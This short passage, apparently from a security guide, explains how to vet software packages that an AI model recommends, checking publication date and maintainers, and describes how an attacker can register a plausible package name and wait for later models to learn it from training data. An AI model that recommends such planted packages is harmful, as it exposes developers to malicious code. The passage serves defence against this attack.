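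It is safer to check when the package first appeared, who maintains it and whether established projects use it. The date is especially useful if the assistant recommended the package from its training, without a search tool. If someone registered the package after the model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned about it, however familiar the name seems. The matching name is then more likely to be a coincidence or an attack than a sign that the recommendation was sound.

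An attacker can get around the date check by registering the name and waiting. Developers may train later models on pages that mention the package, and those models would then have parametric knowledge of it.
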